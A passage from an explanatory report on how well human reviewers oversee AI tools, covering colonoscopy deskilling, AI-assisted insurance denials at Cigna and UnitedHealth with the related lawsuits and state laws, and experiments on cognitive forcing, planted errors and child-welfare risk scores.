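AI also fits this task better than it fits open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can look at a spot the software has marked and check it in seconds, whereas checking a written diagnosis may take nearly as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped more with images than with complex reasoning, but no trial has tested that explanation directly.

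### When doctors lose practice

Colonoscopy is another image-based task in which AI helps. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, software that highlights suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma (the *adenoma detection rate*) from 40.4% to 54.8%.

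In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 of these in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

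The obvious interpretation is *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of use. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth, and so looked less carefully when they worked without it. Hawley had the same worry about Patriot crews.

The Polish study leaves room for other explanations. It did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from those examined before. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and something else may have changed at the centres in those months.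 Scimex notes that the researchers stressed these limits and called for more research.

Three months is also too short to show whether the decline lasts. It might fade as doctors learn to switch between the two ways of working, or get worse as they forget more. In searches in July and August 2026, Sánchez found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, so nobody has yet confirmed the Polish result or ruled it out. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to do regular sessions without the software and compare everyone's unaided detection rates after a year.

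Even if the decline is real, patients may do better overall if their doctor always has the software, because it finds adenomas she would have missed. The lost skill matters when the software is unavailable or fails to highlight a growth. In the second case, only the doctor can correct the error, and her *c* depends on the same skill that the software may be eroding. So if a hospital measures how well its doctors catch the software's errors in the first month, that figure could be too high a year later.

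Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well doctors work without AI. The idea is sensible, although he admits that nobody knows how often to test or how large a decline a test could detect. A hospital with 19 doctors would struggle to grade them individually. At a detection rate of 28%, a doctor who did 50 unaided colonoscopies could easily find adenomas in anywhere from 10 to 18 patients by chance, so a drop of six percentage points would go unnoticed.

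## Insurance denials that a physician must sign

American health insurers employ doctors who decide whether to pay for treatment that other doctors have ordered. An insurer can refuse to pay because the care is not *medically necessary*, but many states require one of its doctors to review the case first. The rule covers only refusals, so software can approve a claim by itself. The reviewing doctor makes a corrective override when she stops a wrong denial, and a harmful one when she approves care the plan shouldn't cover.

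Insurers use software for different tasks in this process. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether a test suited the patient's diagnosis, while UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care.

### Three hundred thousand denials in a hundred hours

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", used a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that an algorithm flagged claims that didn't match the list and sent them to Cigna's medical directors, who signed the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they did this without opening the patient's file, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

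According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. By comparison, an Israeli officer reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, but Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found this implausible because Cigna had been paying such claims before PxDx existed. Cigna also said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to explain further. It said the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care.

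The speed made commercial sense. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, screened by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to save money by paying small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, and added it. The estimated saving was about $135 per denial. If the executives' figures are right, a proper review would have cost more than that, so many of these denials were profitable only because nobody examined them.

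Fast denials can still be correct. Alan Muney, the doctor who developed PxDx, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and a good list might get most cases right. But a list can't account for facts it doesn't contain. Nick van Terheyden's bone pain led his doctor to suspect a vitamin D deficiency, which a $350 blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay for the test, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor had considered the appeal individually and still made a poor decision, which suggests that more time alone would not have fixed every error.

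Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members in California brought a class action alleging that PxDx violated the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

### When a forecast meets a nursing-home stay

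Older patients may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital with a serious injury. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these stays for members of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide benefits under Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. Gene Lokken, a member from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate and seven other patients or their representatives are suing the company on behalf of everyone in a similar position.

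The patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes nH Predict as comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients. UnitedHealth Group gives its own account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The two sides disagree about how the company uses the result.

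| Question | What the patients allege | What UnitedHealth says |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forecast for? | Deciding when to stop paying, whatever the patient's own doctor advises | Planning for discharge and helping to schedule reviews |
| Who denies coverage? | In effect, the model | Only physicians, who review each case without relying on nH Predict |
| Can staff depart from the forecast? | They must keep stays within 1% of the predicted days or face discipline | It denies the allegation |

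About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work for naviHealth. They can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs to be in the facility, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, nH Predict could affect how many people lose coverage. Coordinators use it to help choose when to review a patient's need for care. A forecast that is too short might lead to an earlier review, and so an earlier chance of denial, even if the physician doesn't rely on the forecast. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgment.

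A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise, because UnitedHealth handed the reviews to naviHealth at the same time.

### What the court has decided so far

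The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. Two claims about the insurance contract survived. UnitedHealth promised in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court can examine whether it kept that promise without deciding what treatment anyone needed.

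People normally must finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue, but these patients had not. The court excused them, partly because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process. At that stage of a case, a court assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did either.

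In March 2026, the District Court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluates and pays the relevant staff. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the patients argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they were promised a human review and did not get it. Unlike some other theories of damages, this one does not require showing that any particular denial was wrong. If a court accepts it, a physician's decision has monetary value apart from any errors she would have caught. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the *filed-rate doctrine*, which limits lawsuits over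 prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add that defence on 1 September. Three days later, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins asked both sides to propose new dates, so those dates may have changed.

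### Why 90% reversed doesn't mean 90% wrong

The patients' complaint claims that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". It bases this on an allegation, made "upon information and belief", that over 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or before federal administrative judges. It also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but that figure comes from Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. PBS News Hour gave the same appeal rate for over 49 million denials in 2021.

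Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win. Nobody has reconsidered the other 99,800 denials. Based on the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were right, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, particularly if their own doctors help, so the reversal rate may well exaggerate the error rate among all denials. But some patients with equally strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal. A reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because the patient may have sent new records or the insurer may have decided the claim wasn't worth fighting. A wrong denial is not necessarily the model's error, since a coordinator and a physician also handled the case.

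The same problem affects PxDx, for which Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company about a set of prior-authorisation denials, about 80% of which had been overturned. According to ProPublica, she argued that if Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. She needed to make that claim conditional, because a high reversal rate among the few who appeal shows that the insurer's doctors missed some errors but does not measure how many they missed.

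An insurer could estimate how often its denials are wrong by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of them, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.

### What newer rules ask of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. AI tools may not base their output solely on group data. Doctors who signed batches of denials without opening the patients' files would break this law, even though a licensed physician had nominally made each decision.

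Other states followed, including Texas, which passed a law in 2025 that prohibits automated systems from making a denial, wholly or partly. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. These laws might not have helped Lokken, because the federal override that defeated most of his estate's claims could also have blocked claims under them.

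Medicare Advantage's own rules require a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review any denial on medical grounds, and the plan must consider the patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told plans that they could use software to predict the length of a stay but could not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The patients accuse UnitedHealth of doing something very close to what CMS said plans could not do.

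In January 2026, CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Traditional Medicare had seldom required advance approval, but the pilot introduces AI-assisted review for a limited group of services, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Under CMS's design, technology companies screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must confirm any refusal. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who overrides a denial may cost her employer money.

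| Rule | What the reviewer must consider | Does it require records of review time or reversals? | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | The provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | No, but regulators can inspect the tool | State managed-care and insurance departments |
| Texas | The case itself, since software can't make the denial even in part | No, but the commissioner can audit use of the software | Insurance commissioner |
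| Arizona | The individual case, using independent medical judgment | No | State insurance department |
| Medicare Advantage | Medicare's criteria, the history, the doctor's advice and the notes | Plans publish reversals on appeal and waiting times for prior authorisation, but not review time | CMS |
| WISeR | Medicare's coverage rules and the patient's records | CMS monitors the companies' decisions | CMS |

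### Which rules could expose a rubber stamp

The figures that Medicare Advantage plans publish are the least useful, although they look the most relevant. The rate of reversals on appeal has the selection problem described above. Waiting time is also misleading, because a request can sit in a queue for three days before a doctor spends one second reviewing it.

The inspection and audit powers in California and Texas are more promising, provided that regulators examine the reviewers' work as well as the software. Regulators may not need new records to do this. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one director, Cheryl Dopke, had denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim. A regulator who had asked for the scorecards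 could have detected the problem without having to time the reviews.

The patients suing UnitedHealth may be able to do a similar calculation. The company has agreed to give them data on how many notices it issued telling patients that their coverage was ending. Dividing the number of these cases that its physicians decided by the number of physicians would put an upper limit on the average time they spent on each. A limit of a few seconds would be damning, though a longer one, such as half an hour, would not show that anyone had read the file.

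To find out whether refusals are justified, someone has to check the decisions themselves. CMS could do this in WISeR by sending a random sample of refused requests to clinicians whose pay doesn't depend on the savings, and publishing how many they would have approved.

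## What experiments show about making overrides better

An insurer that re-examined a random sample of its refusals would learn how often its doctors make mistakes, but not how to prevent them. Researchers have tested some remedies by changing what reviewers see, or when they see it, and counting the errors those reviewers catch. Many of these experiments use lay people and hypothetical decisions, so they are only a rough guide to what judges and doctors would do.

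### People with AI, compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

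People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 standard deviations than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly evidence about overrides.

A great deal depended on who was better at the task to begin with. Where the AI was better, people using it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One team had used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

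| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. On the hotel reviews, overrides lowered accuracy by four points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. If so, human review will help least where an agency has bought a tool because it outperforms the staff. But where the law doesn't let the AI decide alone, it matters more how people using the AI compare with people working unaided, and that comparison favours using the AI.

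The same researchers have since built an automated review that covers only generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). In its October 2026 results, drawn from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The margins of error are too wide to say that the shortfall has grown since 2024, but newer AI has not removed it. The exact figures are provisional because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, and because AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with the researchers checking only 30 papers at each stage.

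### Lay people predicting who will miss court

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 lay people to estimate the risk that real defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew what each had done. Only some participants saw a risk tool's estimate.

Participants wrongly flagged 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble when they worked without the tool, and 14.8% when they used it. The tool alone wrongly flagged 10.1%. Of the participants who saw the tool's estimates, 24% outperformed it on their 25 cases and 64% did worse. More confident participants tended to be less accurate, which suggests that a rule may work poorly if it relies on reviewers to know when they are right.

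In one experiment, participants raised the tool's estimate 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white ones. They seem to have reacted to facts the tool had already counted, such as earlier arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants. But *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reports a similar experiment that did not reproduce the racial difference. Participants in that experiment spent a median of ten seconds on each case, so the results of such studies may reflect haste as much as judgment.

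In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting a tool for bail and loan decisions. Almost all of them made people's predictions more accurate, but none led participants to adjust how much they relied on the tool according to how well it performed.

### Explanations, and deciding first

Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference in the 2024 review, although an explanation might help a reviewer see where the AI's reasoning has gone wrong. The 2026 review did find larger gains over unaided people where the AI gave explanations, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. People may also gain from an explanation by accepting more right answers without catching more wrong ones, as the radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did.

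Another approach is *cognitive forcing*, designing the task so that people have to think before they accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

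| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on them. It didn't improve overall accuracy, apparently because participants also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. A hospital might still accept that trade-off if a missed error does much more harm than a needless override.

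The three forcing methods worked about equally well. Participants found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, and when the AI was wrong, they generally did worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. If a hospital lets its doctors choose the most convenient screen, they may therefore pick the one that makes them least careful.

The evidence is mixed on whether people do better when they make their own prediction before seeing the tool's. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, participants who wrote down a prediction first performed almost the same as those who saw the tool's estimate from the start, and their final estimates were closer to the tool's than the other group's were. An earlier experiment by Green and Chen found a benefit from predicting first.

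### Can overseers correct a biased recommendation?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

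Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases whether the AI was fair or biased, so they did not override the biased one more often. Giving them the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This is a problem for the Commission because protecting fundamental rights is one of the aims of the oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act.

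In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So they may have failed partly because they lacked a motive to correct bias, and an explanation or a waiting period won't help much if a reviewer doesn't think correcting bias is her job. Employers would also have to tell her when to override a recommendation, and accept the result when she does.

### Training, feedback and accountability

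The 20-hour course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice. Training might do more if it covered the particular tool's typical errors, such as the kinds of patients it handles badly. A nurse who knew that a sepsis model does not account for leukaemia would know when to doubt it. But a software update could make that training out of date.

Practice alone may not make overrides better. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm and using it for several rounds.

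Feedback on results looks more promising. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which lay people predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, but did considerably worse than a risk tool when they weren't told the outcomes. A bail judge, however, would get feedback only on the defendants she released (the selective labels problem), which could simply make her stricter. A court could balance this feedback by also telling her how defendants like those she detained behaved when other judges released them.

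Accountability may also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a finding that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. But if a reviewer has to justify only her overrides, the easiest course is to agree with the machine.

Officers may also override a risk tool unofficially. In Virginia, the pretrial officers who prepare bail reports must give the court written reasons if they override the tool's recommendation. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reports that many pretrial workers acknowledged changing the tool's inputs or outputs in other ways, some of which left no digital trace. The rules leave room for this. Employment lowers a defendant's score, for example, and one officer said he cared whether a man worked 20 hours a week, not whether he declared the income. An auditor who counts only official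 overrides will miss these adjustments, though Riley's interviews don't show how often they happen or whether they make the score less accurate.

### Fewer cases, or more reviewers

In most of the experiments in the 2024 review, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their combined results showed a gain over the better of the person or the AI alone, but it could easily be due to chance. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI divided the work, though it can't show that the division caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a method of dividing medical cases between software and doctors that was more accurate than either alone.

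One way to divide the work is to give a person only the cases about which the tool is least certain. Another change is to add a second reviewer. Suppose that a tool gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, that 60 of those errors are among the 200 outputs it is least sure of, and that each reviewer corrects 60% of the errors she sees and spoils 5% of the right outputs. If two reviewers judge independently, the results are as follows:

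| Arrangement | Errors fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Net gain if all errors are equally bad | Net gain if the tool's errors are five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer sees everything | 60 | 45 | +15 | +255 |
| One reviewer sees the 200 least certain | 36 | 7 | +29 | +173 |
| Two see everything, and either can override | 84 | 88 | −4 | +332 |
| Two see everything, and both must agree to override | 36 | 2 | +34 | +178 |

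Letting either reviewer override the tool is the worst arrangement if all errors are equally bad, but the best if the tool's errors are much worse than the others. A rule that requires a second reviewer without specifying what happens when the two disagree could therefore help or hurt.

Sending only uncertain cases to a person prevents many harmful overrides, because nobody reviews the other 800 outputs. It also gives the reviewer five times as long for each case. If she then corrected 90% of the errors she saw, she would fix 54, and the results in both columns would be better than if one person reviewed everything. But 40 confident mistakes would go through unreviewed. In courts, the arguments from dignity and the right to a hearing also rule out leaving those 800 decisions to a machine.

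Two reviewers are seldom as independent as assumed in the table. If the second sees the tool's output and the first reviewer's decision, the same plausible mistake can mislead them both. Each could record a judgment before seeing the other's, which takes more time but makes the second opinion useful.

### Planting errors

A reviewer who almost never sees a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of AI advice in recruitment, Dell'Acqua concluded that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is less good, because a very good AI encourages people to stop paying attention. But few patients would accept a cancer detector that had been deliberately made worse.

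Airports use a better method, in which software inserts fake images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. Planted errors give a reviewer something to find without making the real outputs worse. They also provide a measure of her correction rate, the *c* in the first section's formula. If she catches 60 of 100 planted errors, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

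The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, because crude fakes would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. The best source is probably the tool's own past mistakes, once an audit has found them. The method suits hospitals and insurers better than courts, which can't put a fictitious defendant in front of a judge. A hospital can add old scans to a radiologist's list, and an insurer can add old claims to a doctor's queue, provided that the system removes them before anyone acts on the result.

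Reviewers who know that errors are being planted may also start overriding too much. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and planting errors raises the share a reviewer corrects from 40% to 60%, so she fixes two more. If she also becomes more suspicious and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs instead of 0.5%, she introduces about five more errors. The test therefore also needs outputs known to be correct, and evaluators should measure how many of those she rejects as carefully as how many errors she catches.

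### The child-welfare workers who caught the errors

Some of the best evidence that overrides can work outside the laboratory comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. It flags some high-risk reports for mandatory investigation, which workers can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

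A technical fault made some of the scores too high or too low. The workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference is modest, and they still followed most of the false flags.

The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations suggest that they chose well, since the county offered services after a visit in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. After the tool was introduced, the workers investigated more high-risk reports and fewer low-risk ones, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

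De-Arteaga and colleagues think it was crucial that the workers had other information. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's database. The fault had entered some facts into the calculation as zeros, but the database still showed them correctly. The workers also had time to check, and they had made these decisions before the tool existed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none of these advantages. It is an open question whether call workers who have never worked without the score would do as well.

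The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Someone who judged reports mainly on the call would investigate a serious one whatever its score. The outcome for the children is the same either way, but this limits what the study shows about detecting errors. The study also defines an error as a score that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. A worker with access to the records can make up for missing data, but if the tool has the right data and still predicts badly, the records may mislead her too.

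### Proving that oversight works before using the tool

Green would make evidence of this kind a condition of using an algorithm at all. He calls his proposal *institutional oversight*, and it has two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision. It must produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a person checking every output.
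2. The agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) makes the similar but narrower proposal that regulators should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Both proposals put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the tool, whereas most existing rules only require an agency to appoint a reviewer.

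The most serious objection is that good evidence is hard to get before a tool is approved. Allegheny County could not have submitted De-Arteaga's findings, because they came from a fault that appeared after the tool was in use. Laboratory studies can be done earlier, but a legislature shouldn't approve a bail tool on the basis that lay people used it well for ten seconds at a time. The agency would need to run a limited trial with its own staff, like the one in Dane County, and would need approval first for the trial and then for general use.

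Such a trial would need about 4,700 cases with the tool and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 87%. A small county might take years to hear that many cases. Counties could share the results of a single large trial, but their judges and cutoffs differ, so a tool that helps in one county might not help in another.

Delaying a tool for review can also harm patients and defendants, if the tool would have prevented some of the mistakes that doctors and judges make without algorithms. Nobody requires doctors and judges to prove their accuracy before they make decisions. The harm from delay is a good reason to speed up trials of promising tools but a weak reason to skip them, since Virginia used its sentencing score for years without reducing either incarceration or crime.

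Public approval has its own problems. Voters may like an inaccurate tool or reject an accurate one. In Pennsylvania, years of protest weakened a sentencing tool so much that most of the judges in Pruss's study ignored it. Public review also suits weapons poorly, because an enemy could learn from published test results which decoys fool the operators. A security-cleared panel independent of the Pentagon could examine the evidence instead, though the public would have to trust the panel. Green's proposal concerns government agencies, so private hospitals and insurers would need a separate rule.

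The evidence can also go out of date. The radiologists using the blood-clot software were rejecting far fewer of its positive findings by the second year, so a test from the first month might no longer have reflected how they worked. If approval expired after two years, or whenever the software changed substantially, the agency would have to test its reviewers again.
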